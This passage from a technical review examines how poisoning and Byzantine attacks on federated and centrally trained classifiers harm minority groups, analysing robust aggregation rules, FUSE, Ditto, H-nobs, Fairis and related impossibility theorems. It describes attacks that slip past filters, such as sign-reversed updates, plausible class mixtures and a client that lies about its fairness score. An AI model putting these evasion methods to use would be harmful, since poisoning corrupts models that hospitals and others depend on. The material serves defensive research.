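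Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that a robust rule's worst-case error without any attackers increases with the number of attackers it can tolerate. The skin results fit this pattern. Averaging scored 49.6%, a trimmed mean that guards against one attacker scored 46.5%, and one that guards against two, which with six clients is the median, scored 44.3%. The breast cancer scores follow the same order, at 82.0%, 80.5% and 79.2%. The heart results don't, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the worst case.

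### Separating the attack from the lost data

When a large hospital turns malicious, the model receives harmful updates and loses the honest updates that the hospital would otherwise have sent. A robust rule may block the harmful updates, but it can't replace the missing honest ones.

To tell these apart, Malkani trained a third model for every attacker, with that hospital absent and all the others honest. The remaining hospitals processed the same batches of patients in the same order as in the other two runs, except under an attack that sent random noise. The total change in score then splits into two parts:

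$$M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{clean}} = \underbrace{(M_{\text{absent}} - M_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{lost data}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{absent}})}_{\text{attack damage}}$$

All three scores cover the same honest clients. The next table shows the two parts, in points, when the largest client attacks.

| Rule | Cleveland (heart): lost data | Cleveland: attack damage | Barcelona (skin): lost data | Barcelona: attack damage |
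|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Geometric median | −15.0 | −1.4 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Weighted FedAvg | −1.9 | −15.7 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Weighted median | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Weighted geometric median | −5.3 | −9.0 | −14.6 | −19.5 |
| Weighted centred clipping | −3.1 | −11.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |

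With equal weights, most of the drop under the robust rules comes from the missing data. Without the control, someone testing the median on heart disease would see an 18.8-point drop and might conclude that the median had failed to stop the attack.

Missing data explains only part of the loss in the heart figures. The loss from Cleveland's absence was 19.1 points under the median, 8.2 under FedAvg and only 1.9 under weighted FedAvg, although the same records were missing each time, so most of the median's loss must come from how it combines the three remaining hospitals. It gives each hospital an equal vote, which means Switzerland and Long Beach can together outvote Hungary, even though Hungary has more records than both combined. The control shows that the attack did little direct harm, but the choice of rule still accounts for much of the loss.

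The robust rules also gave little benefit on this dataset. When Cleveland attacked, the total drop was 15.4 points under FedAvg and larger under the median, the geometric median and clipping. Averaged over all four possible attackers, accuracy was 64.3% with FedAvg and between 64.1% and 65.0% with the three robust rules. The defences clearly helped on the other two datasets. On skin lesions, a single attacker reduced the average score by 9.4 points under FedAvg and by 2.2 to 5.5 points under the robust rules.

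Weighting updates by sample size makes an attack by Barcelona far more damaging. Under the weighted median, the attack reduced balanced accuracy to about 12%, roughly the level of random guessing among eight classes. The weights did much less harm when the server first selected or trimmed updates by counting each client equally, then applied the weights. With a trimmed mean of this kind, the attack damage was 3.0 points. Weighting can also cause problems when the attacker holds well under 50% of the training data. The largest breast cancer region has 28.6%, and weights increased the damage from its attack by 2.2 to 7.6 points under every robust rule.

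The same controls show what an honest hospital would lose by staying out, because Malkani tested each model on patients from the hospital that had not taken part. A hospital that stayed out lost up to 34.4 points on heart disease and up to 42.0 on skin lesions. Under the weighted median and weighted geometric median, however, the five smaller skin centres lost at most 0.7 points, because they had almost no influence on the model even when they took part.

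### An attack that stays within the honest range

In one attack, the malicious hospital sends the mean of the honest values minus one standard deviation for each parameter, so no single value stands out. On the heart disease data, this was the mildest attack on average.

The worst-served honest hospital was almost unaffected under FedAvg (−0.3 ± 0.4 points), but it lost 9.5 ± 0.8 points under the median and 8.6 ± 0.9 under the geometric median. The loss under the median is about three times the gain that the same rule gave the worst-served hospital when nobody attacked.

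In an invented example, three honest hospitals send 0, 10 and 11 for some parameter. Their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is about 5, so the attacker sends 2, which is about one standard deviation below the mean.

| | Honest values only | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 5.75 |
| Median | 10.0 | 6.0 |

When one of four clients uses this attack, the mean always moves by a quarter of a standard deviation. Here the median moves more than three times as far, because the attacker has changed which values are in the middle. The median would move less if the honest values around it were closer together.

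The false values probably don't account for all of the 9.5 points. The attacker's honest update is also missing, and the controls show that the median performs poorly with three hospitals. Malkani left attacks of this type out of the table above because the attacker calculates its values partly from its own honest update. This returns some of the missing information to the model and can distort the split between the two effects by as much as 24.9 points.

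### Simple models and very small test sets

The models for heart disease and breast cancer were linear. For skin lesions, Malkani trained only a linear final layer on top of a fixed image network. This made thousands of runs practical and gave every rule the same image features, but a fully trained network might produce different distances between hospitals, and so a different ranking of their influence.

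Some groups are tiny. Switzerland has 16 test patients, so each one accounts for more than six points of accuracy. The breast cancer test data include only 32 deaths, two of them in Europe and one in Canada, so Malkani excluded both regions from the worst-region score. The confidence intervals cover variation between random seeds but not the uncertainty from having so few patients. A result with an interval of half a point could therefore change considerably with another 16 Swiss patients.

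The audit also has only one author. Malkani wrote down the rules for choosing settings before the main runs, but had to amend two of them in October 2026, one because the learning rate it selected for skin lesions did not let training settle. But the code exactly reproduced the benchmark's published heart-disease accuracy of 74.8%, and Malkani released the code with the records of every run.

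## Federated methods designed to be both fair and robust

Krum, the median and centred clipping were designed to stop attackers, and they affected the worst-served hospital only as a side effect. Other federated methods aim for both fairness and security. In this literature, *fairness* usually means that the shared model is about equally accurate for every client. This does not guarantee good worst-group accuracy, because a group can be spread thinly over many clients, and because accuracy also becomes more equal when it falls for the best-served clients.

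### Why the two aims collide

Many of these methods build on *q-fair learning*, which Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed. Ordinary federated training minimises a weighted average of the clients' losses. q-fair learning first raises each loss to a power:

$$\min_w \; \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

Here $F_k$ is the loss of client *k* and $p_k$ its usual weight. The gradient of each term is $p_k F_k^q \nabla F_k$, so the method multiplies a client's ordinary gradient by $F_k^q$. With *q* = 0 this is ordinary training, and with a very large *q* only the client with the highest loss matters. Li and colleagues found that the method reduced the variance of accuracy across clients by 45% on average, without changing overall accuracy.

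A robust rule that treats large updates as suspect works against fairness. Suppose three clients train a model with one parameter, and the server discards the update with the largest absolute value and averages the other two.

| Client | Loss | Ordinary update | Update with *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common data, honest | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Rare data, honest | 2.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Attacker | – | −1.9 | −1.9 |

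In ordinary training, the server discards the attacker's update and the average is +1.0. With *q* = 1, it discards the update from the client with rare data, so the average is −0.7 and the model moves in the wrong direction. A plain average of all three updates would have been +0.2.

The server can't determine from the size of an update alone whether a client is honest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FUSE* that the server receives only the product of the loss factor and the ordinary update, and a high loss with a small update can give the same product as a low loss with a large one. Clients could report their losses separately, but this would reveal something about their data, and an attacker could lie. Bucketing dilutes a large update by averaging it with others, but it doesn't show why the update was large.

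An attacker may not need to forge an update. A client that follows the protocol but trains on flipped labels is likely to have a high loss, so q-fair learning gives it extra influence, much as JTT gives extra weight to poisoned examples.

### Looking for minority clients that resemble each other

Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning on non-i.i.d. data*, try to tell minority clients from attackers before the server excludes anyone. They expect minority clients to resemble each other and an attacker to stand alone. They propose three detectors:

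1. Minority clients publish attributes such as sex or ethnicity. The server forms groups of at least *k* similar clients, and rejects an update only if its distance from the centre of its own group is an outlier.
2. The server fits a mixture of several Gaussian distributions to the updates and rejects those that are very unlikely under the whole mixture.
3. The server runs DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of any shape, and rejects updates that belong to no cluster.

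The tests used census records (Adult), Olympic athletes and a bank's marketing calls. The minorities were Black people, South Asian athletes and divorced customers. In each test, one malicious client had flipped some of its labels. The baseline was a filter that measures every client's distance from a single overall average. This table shows how many honest minority updates each detector wrongly rejected over 100 rounds:

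| Data | Baseline | Published attributes | Gaussian mixture | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 183 | 102 | 131 | 126 |
| Athletes | 385 | 213 | 227 | 234 |
| Bank marketing | 271 | 158 | 172 | 164 |

If all 19 minority clients in the Adult test took part in every round, the best detector cut the server's rejection rate for their updates from about 10% to 5%. Khandpur Singh and colleagues also found that, with two local training steps and groups of three, accuracy on the minority clients' data rose from 91.3% to 95.9% on Adult, from 94.0% to 96.9% on the athlete data and from 91.6% to 97.4% on the bank data.

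But they don't report how often the detectors rejected the attacker, and a server that accepted everyone would have a perfect score in the table. The detector based on published attributes may come close to doing that for minority clients. Its results were best with *k* = 3, and if the distances in a group of three are $a \le b \le c$, the usual quartile rule rejects only distances above

$$\frac{b+c}{2} + 1.5 \cdot \frac{c-a}{2}$$

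This is always at least *c*, and the lower limit is always at most *a*, so the rule can't reject anyone in such a group. With 19 or 20 minority clients, the grouping procedure forms five groups of three and one slightly larger group. An attacker who claims to belong to the minority would therefore usually avoid rejection. According to the paper, *k* must be large enough for outliers to stand out.

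The accuracy figures also look too high. A model trained on the pooled Adult data classified only 87.3% of Black people correctly, well below the federated results. The 19 minority clients held 1,500 records each, or 28,500 in total, but the dataset has only 4,228 records of Black people. The experiment must have reused records, so some probably appeared in both the training and test data. Reuse would also make the minority clients more alike than real clients are, which helps any method that looks for clusters.

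The idea has limits even with better data. In the Adult test, minority clients were 38% of the total, so each had many others like it. The only hospital treating a rare condition would still look isolated, while several attackers who sent similar updates could form their own cluster.

### Ditto: a personal model for each client

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, avoid asking one model to suit everybody. The clients still train a shared model $w^*$, but each client also trains a personal model $v_k$ that never leaves the device:

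$$\min_{v_k} \; F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2$$

The first term fits the personal model to the client's own data, and the second keeps it close to the shared model. With λ = 0 the client trains only on its own data, and with a very large λ it gets the shared model.

Suppose a client's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(v-5)^2$, so 5 fits its data best. The best personal value is then $(5+\lambda w^*)/(1+\lambda)$. The table compares a shared model that doesn't reflect the client's data ($w^* = 0$) with one that an attacker has pushed to $w^* = -100$.

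| λ | Personal value if $w^* = 0$ | Personal value if $w^* = -100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −47.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −90.5 |

A small λ helps in both cases, but it also means the client learns less from other clients. Clients with very few examples have the greatest need to learn from others. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and generalisation.

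"Ditto: Fair and Robust Federated Learning Through Personalization" tests its method against four attacks: flipped or random labels, random updates, and scaled-up updates that overwhelm the average. It compares Ditto with defences including Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and gradient clipping. Averaged over all datasets and attacks, Ditto's accuracy on honest clients was about six points higher than the strongest robust baseline's. Ditto also reduced the variance in accuracy across clients by about 10% compared with the leading fair methods. Neither figure measures accuracy for the worst-served client.

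Sun and colleagues later measured accuracy for the worst-served 10% of clients, and Ditto did much less well. On CIFAR-10, when attackers sent the honest average with its sign reversed, Ditto's accuracy was 75.1% overall but only 24.6% for the worst-served clients. Plain q-fair averaging, which has no defence, reached 76.5% and 66.9%. When attackers sent large random updates, Ditto's figures fell to 15.6% and 5.3%. The results may depend on λ, but they show that a personal model doesn't make it safe to leave the shared one unprotected. Ditto does let the server train the shared model with any robust rule.

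Personal models also help a minority group only when its members are concentrated in their own clients. If every hospital has two patients with a rare disease, each hospital's personal model mostly fits its other patients.

### Removing the largest updates, or both extremes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues, in *H-nobs* (2023), combine q-fair learning with the kind of filter in the three-client example. The server discards a fixed share β of the updates, always the longest, and averages the rest. They chose this filter because it comes with a guarantee that doesn't require clients to have similar data. If a share α ≤ β of the clients are malicious, the result *G* satisfies

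$$\lVert G - \nabla H \rVert \le \frac{2\alpha}{1-\beta} \lVert \nabla H \rVert + \max_i \lVert g_i - \nabla H \rVert$$

where $\nabla H$ is the average gradient that the clients would produce if all were honest, and $g_i$ is the gradient of honest client *i*. The last term is the distance of the most unusual honest client from the average. The guarantee is therefore weakest when one client has very different data, and it holds even if the server rejects that client in every round.

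The experiments divided a spam dataset among 20 clients, eight with only spam and 12 with only legitimate email. Zhou and colleagues measured the variance of accuracy across honest clients, not the accuracy of the worst one. With nobody attacking, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy, no filter | Variance, no filter | Accuracy, filter removes 20% | Variance, filter removes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
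| Ordinary (*q* = 0) | 92.5% | 480 | 92.5% | 396 |
| q-fair (*q* = 1) | 91.3% | 269 | 91.9% | 331 |
| q-fair (*q* = 2) | 86.9% | 156 | 89.0% | 243 |

Moving from *q* = 0 to *q* = 1 cuts the variance by 44% without the filter, but by only 16% with it. The paper attributes the smaller reduction to the filter removing updates that would have made the model fairer.

Four malicious clients then flipped signs, flipped labels or used one of two subtler attacks, one of which was tested at two strengths. The lowest accuracy under attack was 81.5% for H-nobs, 71.1% for q-fair learning with a trimmed mean and 61.1% without a defence. The variance differed so much between attacks that Zhou and colleagues drew no conclusion about fairness under attack.

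The audit by Sun and colleagues is more informative because it counts which clients' updates H-nobs rejects. Each round had ten honest clients and four attackers, and the server was set to remove four updates. Over seven attacks, H-nobs rejected between 22% and 36% of the updates from the highest-loss fifth of honest clients, depending on the dataset. Under its worst attack on handwritten digits, it rejected 92% of these clients' updates. Removing four honest updates at random would have rejected 40% of them.

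On every dataset, at least one attack always got past the filter. Reversing the sign of the average honest update is an obvious candidate, because an average of differing updates is usually shorter than most of them. The filter then keeps the attackers, and all four clients it rejects are honest. Under this attack, accuracy for the worst-served 10% of clients on CIFAR-10 was 0.4%.

Basharat, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, proposed removing the shortest updates too, since an attacker can also do harm with very small ones. In the three-client example, removing one update from each end leaves only the attacker's −1.9, so this doesn't solve the basic problem. They tested the method on spam and digits, again with four attackers among 20 clients, and added privacy noise to the updates. When the attackers sent random noise in the spam test, the two-sided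 filter with *q* = 1 reached 92.0% accuracy with a variance of 116, compared with 89.1% and 350 for the one-sided filter.

That comparison may mix results from different experimental conditions. For *q* = 0 and *q* = 0.5, the one-sided filter's accuracy and variance are identical to those *H-nobs* reports for training without attackers on a different division of the data, so Basharat and colleagues may have reused those figures. They report no worst-client accuracy either, and their results show why variance is a poor substitute. Krum had the lowest variance, 63, but its accuracy was only 75.0%.

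### FUSE: is the update a plausible mixture of classes?

FUSE keeps q-fair learning but looks at the direction of an update as well as its size. It needs a small labelled dataset that the server trusts, with 20 examples per class in the main experiments. In each round:

1. The server uses the trusted examples of each class *c* to compute $g_c$, the update that training on that class alone would produce.
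2. For each client's update $u_i$, it finds the non-negative amounts $a_c$ of these class updates that reproduce $u_i$ as closely as possible.
3. It rejects clients whose amounts add up to more than 2.5 times the median total, up to a set number of rejections *f*.
4. It spends any remaining rejections on the clients with the largest *leftover*, the part of the update that no mixture can explain.
5. It combines the accepted updates and scales the result down when the clients' estimated losses are high, so that the steps don't become too large.

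The leftover is the squared distance between the update and its closest mixture, as a share of the update's squared length:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert u_i - \sum_c a_c g_c \rVert^2}{\lVert u_i \rVert^2}$$

An honest client whose data contain a share $p_c$ of each class $c$ should send roughly $F_i^q \sum_c p_c g_c$. The coefficients on the $g_c$ then sum to $F_i^q$. BOBA also compares updates with class mixtures, but with coefficients that sum to 1.

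In a simple case with two classes, let the class updates be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the median total be 1:

| Client | Update | Total | Leftover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, high loss | (0.2, 1.8) | 2.0 | 0% | Passes both tests |
| Attacker, enlarged update | (3, 3) | 6.0 | 0% | Fails on size |
| Attacker, partly reversed update | (−1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 80% | Fails on leftover |
| Attacker, plausible mixture | (1.8, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0% | Passes both tests |

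The experiments had 100 honest clients, ten of which took part in each round, plus four attackers. Sun and colleagues used seven attacks and five random seeds. The table gives the accuracy (%) they measured for the worst-served 10% of clients. "Worst attack" means the most damaging of the seven for each seed.

| Data | q-fair, no attack | FUSE, no attack | FUSE, worst attack | Best other method, worst attack |
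|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 67.3 | 73.9 | 63.6 | 30.5 (FLTrust) |
| MNIST digits | 90.7 | 89.2 | 87.1 | 79.6 (FLTrust) |
| EMNIST letters and digits | 57.1 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 50.2 (FLTrust) |
| AG-News articles | 69.0 | 69.6 | 63.8 | 48.2 (Krum) |

FLTrust also relies on trusted data, from which the server computes a clean update. FUSE's 33-point lead over FLTrust on CIFAR-10 is by far the strongest result for worst-served clients among the methods in this section. FUSE also rejected only 0% to 10% of honest high-loss clients' updates early in training, while it removed 86% to 100% of the attackers' updates. The exception was a subtle attack on AG-News, where it caught no attackers and rejected 68% of honest high-loss clients' updates.

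These figures assume that the server is given the correct number of attackers. In the runs without an attack, that number was zero, so the server rejected no clients. When Sun and colleagues set it to four but included no attackers, the server rejected four of the ten honest clients in every round, and the clients with the highest losses kept only 53% to 79% of their influence. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than three points, so a designer might not notice the problem. A flexible threshold rejected only 3% to 6% of honest updates, but it caught 71% to 79% of attackers instead of 88% to 97%.

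The limit on size could also exclude the clients that q-fair learning is most meant to help. With *q* = 1, an honest client fails the test if its loss is more than about 2.5 times the median. The proof that FUSE can identify every attacker assumes even more uniform clients, with each honest client's total within a factor of about 1.6 of the median. In a sample of 100 honest updates on CIFAR-10, the middle 80% of losses lay between 0.81 and 1.18, so few clients came near the limit. In the network that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues trained on CelebA, however, the average loss on blond men was about 27 times that on non-blond men, so a client with mostly blond men in its data could easily fail.

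Attackers can also do harm while passing the tests. On CIFAR-10, plausible but harmful mixtures lowered FUSE's final accuracy to 65.6%, from 82.4% without an attack. On the image datasets, FUSE checks only the parameters of the classifier, the part of the network that turns image features into a class. Training collapsed on all three of these datasets when attackers left those parameters alone and corrupted the rest. Checking every parameter did not prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10.

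### Whose data does the server trust?

Sun and colleagues assume that the server has clean labelled examples, but federated learning is attractive mainly where data are hard to collect centrally. A company could pay people to label public photographs, whereas a group of hospitals would probably have to ask one or two members for patient records. Those records would then determine which updates count as normal.

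The trusted set may also contain no minority examples, as can happen in central training. A trusted set of 20 random examples per class has about a 36% chance of including no waterbirds on land and about a 31% chance of including no blond men.

Adding a few minority examples to the trusted set would not be enough, because FUSE averages all the trusted examples of a class into one direction. The method assumes that a class looks the same everywhere and that clients differ only in how much of each class they have. A client whose waterbirds all stand on land violates this assumption, and may have a large leftover even if one of the 20 trusted birds also stands on land. The server could compute a separate direction for each known combination of class and background, but Sun and colleagues did not try this.

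The FUSE experiments included clients whose images had altered colours, rotations or visual corruption, while the trusted images stayed normal. FUSE rejected only about 1% to 2% of the honest updates, and clients with high losses kept at least 98.5% of their influence. These results are encouraging, but the tests did not include a rare group for which a shortcut suggests the wrong class, as a land background does for waterbirds.

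### Fairis: when the attacker's update looks normal

Some attackers want the model to treat one group badly while its overall accuracy stays high, so they don't need to send unusual updates. To counter this, *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) weights each client by how fair its model is. Its main setting is a group of banks predicting who will default.

Each client reports a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1, the *equal opportunity difference*. Among people who truly belong in the positive class, it is the gap between two groups in the share that the model correctly identifies. The client's weight is then

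$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - s_k}{\sum_j (\eta - s_j)}$$

where η is slightly greater than 1. A less fair client always gets less weight, but never zero.

Suppose an attacker's model has a score of 0.85 and two honest clients have 0.22 each:

| Client | Weight, η = 1.01 | Weight, η = 1.32 | Weight, η = 1.01, attacker reports 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 9.2% | 17.6% | 39.0% |
| Each honest client | 45.4% | 41.2% | 30.5% |

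The main weakness, shown in the last column, is that an attacker who lies about its score gets more weight than either honest client. Trivedi and colleagues say that they assume honest reports and that enforcing honesty would require proof that each client computed its score correctly.

Under that assumption, an attacker whose accuracy stayed within 0.04 of normal on Taiwanese credit data received 41% to 54% less weight than it would under equal weighting of all clients. This figure measures the attacker's influence, not accuracy for the worst-served group. Fairis gives no such protection when honest clients are already as unfair as the attacker. The paper names FairTrade as the strongest published competitor against this kind of attack and calls a direct comparison with it the most important missing experiment.

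The weighting could also penalise honest clients that have few minority examples. If a bank has only ten minority borrowers in the positive class, one different prediction changes their true positive rate by ten percentage points. A bank whose model does badly on those ten people loses influence, even if no other client has records like those.

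## What can be proved about small groups in poisoned data

The experiments don't settle whether a better filter could always remove the poisoned examples and keep the minority ones. A simple counting argument suggests that no filter could always do this without information from outside the training set.

The following case is an illustration, not an experiment. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land, and a 1% attack adds about 48 poisons. Suppose the attacker adds eight more, so that the numbers match. The poisons are also pictures of waterbirds on land, just like the genuine ones, but their label is "landbird". The training set now has 112 pictures of the same kind, half with each label, and two histories could have produced it:

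| | Labelled "waterbird" | Labelled "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| History A | 56 clean images | 56 poisons |
| History B | 56 poisons | 56 clean images |

The training data are identical in both histories, so any method treats them the same way. A filter that removes all the poisons in history A therefore removes all the clean images in history B. If a model labels a share *a* of new pictures of this kind "waterbird", its accuracy on them is *a* in history A and 1 − *a* in history B, so it is at most 50% in at least one history.

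A person who looked at the pictures would see waterbirds, but that is outside information. The assumption that a bird's class doesn't depend on its background is also outside information, and it would let a model learn from the 1,057 waterbirds on water. Knowing a limit on the number of poisons would help too. If one set had 56 images and the other had 48, a defender who knew that there were at most 48 poisons could conclude that the larger set was genuine. The defender couldn't conclude this if the attacker could add as many poisons as the group has members.

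### Every filter needs an assumption

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make a similar point about backdoors, using examples instead of a theorem. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then made the model more likely to answer "cat". Some triggers exist without an attacker. In unmodified ImageNet, tennis balls are so closely tied to their own class that adding one to another photograph can change the model's answer to "tennis ball". They conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack.

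One such assumption is bad for small groups. Some defences guarantee that a prediction will stay the same if an attacker changes up to *r* training examples, and they rely on useful features appearing in more than *r* examples. If *r* is 56, relabelling all 56 waterbirds on land can't change a guaranteed prediction, so those images can't have decided it, whatever method produced the guarantee. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features important for accuracy appear in only a few examples, so these defences can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisons while staying accurate.

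Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. If $g(k)$ is the model's average output on examples with some feature when *k* such examples are in the training set, the feature's strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

The output here measures the model's confidence in the recorded label. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more photograph of the breed quickly improves accuracy on it. If there were no attack, or only a weak one, a filter that removes the examples with the strongest feature might therefore remove photographs of the rare breed.

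Another option is to keep every plausible group and decide later which are real. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, study how to estimate the centre of each group in a dataset when outliers outnumber the smallest one. If there are *k* real groups, the smallest has a share *w* of the data and outliers have a share ε, an attacker can build about ε/*w* fake groups that look like the smallest. Any method that is sure to find every real centre must then return at least

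$$k + \frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

candidates. With four real groups, a smallest group of 1% and 5% outliers, that makes nine candidates, of which five may be fake. When the real groups are far enough apart, the algorithm by Dmitriev and colleagues finds all their centres with a list not much longer than this minimum. The small group survives, but someone still has to work out which candidates are genuine. The result is about estimating centres, and it would take more work to turn it into a way of training a classifier.

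### A theorem about examples with high loss

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove a narrower result about methods that select examples by their loss. They consider four groups, formed by two classes and two values of another attribute. The attacker flips the labels of images from the group that is easiest for the network.

Let $p_g$ be the average probability that the network gives to the correct label in group *g*, and $p_{\max}$ the highest of these averages. The poisons look just like other images from the easiest group, so the network gives their false labels an average probability of $1 - p_{\max}$. The lemma assumes that the easiest group has a higher average than flipped images from any group would have, or $p_{\max} > 1 - p_g$ for every *g*. Rearranging this gives

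$$p_g > 1 - p_{\max} \quad \text{for every } g$$

so the network is less confident in the poisons' labels than in those of any legitimate group, including the minority.

The lemma does little more than restate its assumption, which the paper justifies by saying that a realistic attacker can add only a few poisons. The assumption seems reasonable for CelebA. A group's average probability is at least $e^{-L}$, where *L* is its average loss. In the network trained without poisons, the average losses were 0.07 for non-blond men and 1.90 for blond men, which imply average probabilities of at least 0.93 and 0.15. These sum to more than 1, as the assumption requires, though poisoned training could change them.

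The theorem then compares one random poison with one random example from a legitimate group. Let $\mu_p$ and $\mu_c$ be the average probabilities for the two, and suppose that both have the same standard deviation σ and vary independently. If

$$\sigma \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon}} - 1} \;\cdot\; \frac{\mu_c - \mu_p}{2}$$

then the poison has the higher loss with probability greater than 1 − ε.

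The proof uses the midpoint between the two averages. If the clean example's probability is above the midpoint and the poison's is below it, the poison has the higher loss. Cantelli's inequality uses the standard deviation $\sigma$ to limit how often a quantity is far from its average in one direction. If *d* is half the distance between the averages, the inequality implies that each example is on its own side of the midpoint with probability at least $d^2/(\sigma^2+d^2)$. Because the two vary independently, both are on the correct side with probability at least the square of that bound.

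For 90% confidence and a gap of 0.4 between the averages, the condition is

$$\sigma \le 0.233 \times 0.2 \approx 0.047$$

This condition is strict. If a group's probabilities were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, their standard deviation would be 0.17. But much of the strictness comes from the proof. Applying the same inequality directly to the difference between the two examples would allow a standard deviation of 0.094. If the probabilities roughly followed a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.22 would be small enough. The conclusion may therefore hold in many cases where the theorem's condition fails.

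Under these conditions, a method like JTT that gives extra weight to high-loss examples can't select most of the minority without also selecting most of the poisons. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call this an impossibility result and conclude that a loss threshold will fail to separate the two. That is true for a method that selects everything above one threshold, but the loss can still be useful because the poisons have higher losses than the minority. A defender could discard the examples with the highest losses and upweight those with the next highest, as DORO does.

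As before, the difficulty is deciding how many images to discard. An order that is right for 90% of pairs also doesn't cleanly separate poisons from minority images. With 48 poisons and 56 minority images, about 269 of the 2,688 possible pairs would be in the wrong order.

The theorem doesn't cover poisons with a visible trigger, because the network may treat them differently from the original images. It also doesn't cover attacks that keep the labels correct. In the counting example, the attacker flips labels in the smallest group instead of the easiest one. If the network doesn't favour either label, both halves have the same loss, so loss can't be used to tell them apart.

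### How much unfairness an attacker can force

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) turns an argument much like the counting example into a general theorem. The attacker controls each training example with probability α, independently of the others, and can replace the controlled examples with anything. The attacker also knows the clean data, the population they came from and the learning method. The learner sees only the corrupted data and must choose a classifier from a fixed set. One of the paper's measures of unfairness is the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction.

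The proof uses two populations that differ only in two rare kinds of input:

| Input | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (common) | Large group, positive | Large group, positive |
| 2 (common) | Small group, negative | Small group, negative |
| 3 (rare) | Small group, positive | Large group, negative |
| 4 (rare) | Large group, negative | Small group, positive |

Inputs 3 and 4 together make up a share α/(1 − α) of the population. If the data come from A, the attacker replaces every example it controls with B's version of input 3 or 4, and if they come from B, it uses A's version. The two versions become equally common, so A and B produce the same corrupted data. The learner can choose between two classifiers, one correct for A and the other for B. In at least one of the populations, the learner will pick the wrong classifier at least half the time, and more data of the same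 kind won't help.

If the small group has a share $P_0$ of the population, the wrong classifier's gap is larger than the right one's by at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0(1-P_0)(1-\alpha)},\; 1\right\}$$

The table shows the effect, in percentage points, when the attacker controls 1% of the data. The last column follows from the populations in the proof but isn't part of the theorem.

| Small group's share | Extra overall error | Extra gap in positive predictions | Fall in accuracy on the small group |
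|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 51.0 | 50.5 |

The harm grows as the group shrinks because the attacker's budget is a share of the whole dataset. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, an attacker who controls 100 can imitate 2% of a group of 5,000 or all of a group of 100.

In a second construction by Konstantinov and Lampert, the attacker forces the learner to return a classifier that has the best possible overall accuracy but a gap that is too large by at least α/(2$P_0$), or five points for a 10% group. They also prove a version for the equal opportunity difference, the measure that Fairis uses. For a task with the same proportions of blond men and women as CelebA, a 1% attacker could force an extra difference of 59 points.

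These bounds show that a task this hard exists, not that CelebA or any other real dataset is this hard. The first construction is rather extreme, since nearly everyone in the large group is positive and nearly everyone in the small one is negative. With a 10% group, even the right classifier has a gap of 94.4 points, and the wrong one has a gap of 100. The bounds also depend on which classifiers are available. If one of them gives everybody the same answer, the learner can always be perfectly fair by choosing it, however inaccurate it is.

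Konstantinov and Lampert also give learners whose worst-case unfairness grows at the same rate, α/$P_0$. One of them does this, given enough data, by minimising a weighted sum of error and unfairness on the corrupted examples. But the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ widely. If an attacker controls 1% of the data and the group makes up 10%, the lower bound on the extra unfairness is 5.6 points, while the corresponding term in the upper bound is 92 points. These results assume a single dataset of unknown quality, so a defender who also has a trusted dataset may be able to do better.

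### Protecting a group from changes to other people's data

The attacker in these proofs can concentrate its changes where they do the most harm. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, ICML 2024) proposes protection that depends on which groups' data is changed. If a group's own data is untouched, corruption elsewhere should hardly affect the model's average prediction for that group.

Let *p* be the model trained on *n* clean examples and $p'$ the one trained on corrupted data. For every group *C* on a list given in advance, they require

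$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x)-p'(x))\,\mathbf{1}(x \in C)\big]\Big| \;\le\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{labels}}(C) + \Delta_{\text{examples}}(C)}{n} + \varepsilon$$

with high probability. Here $\Delta_{\text{labels}}(C)$ is the change in the number of positive labels in the group, $\Delta_{\text{examples}}(C)$ counts examples added to or removed from it, and ε is a small allowance. Groups may overlap.

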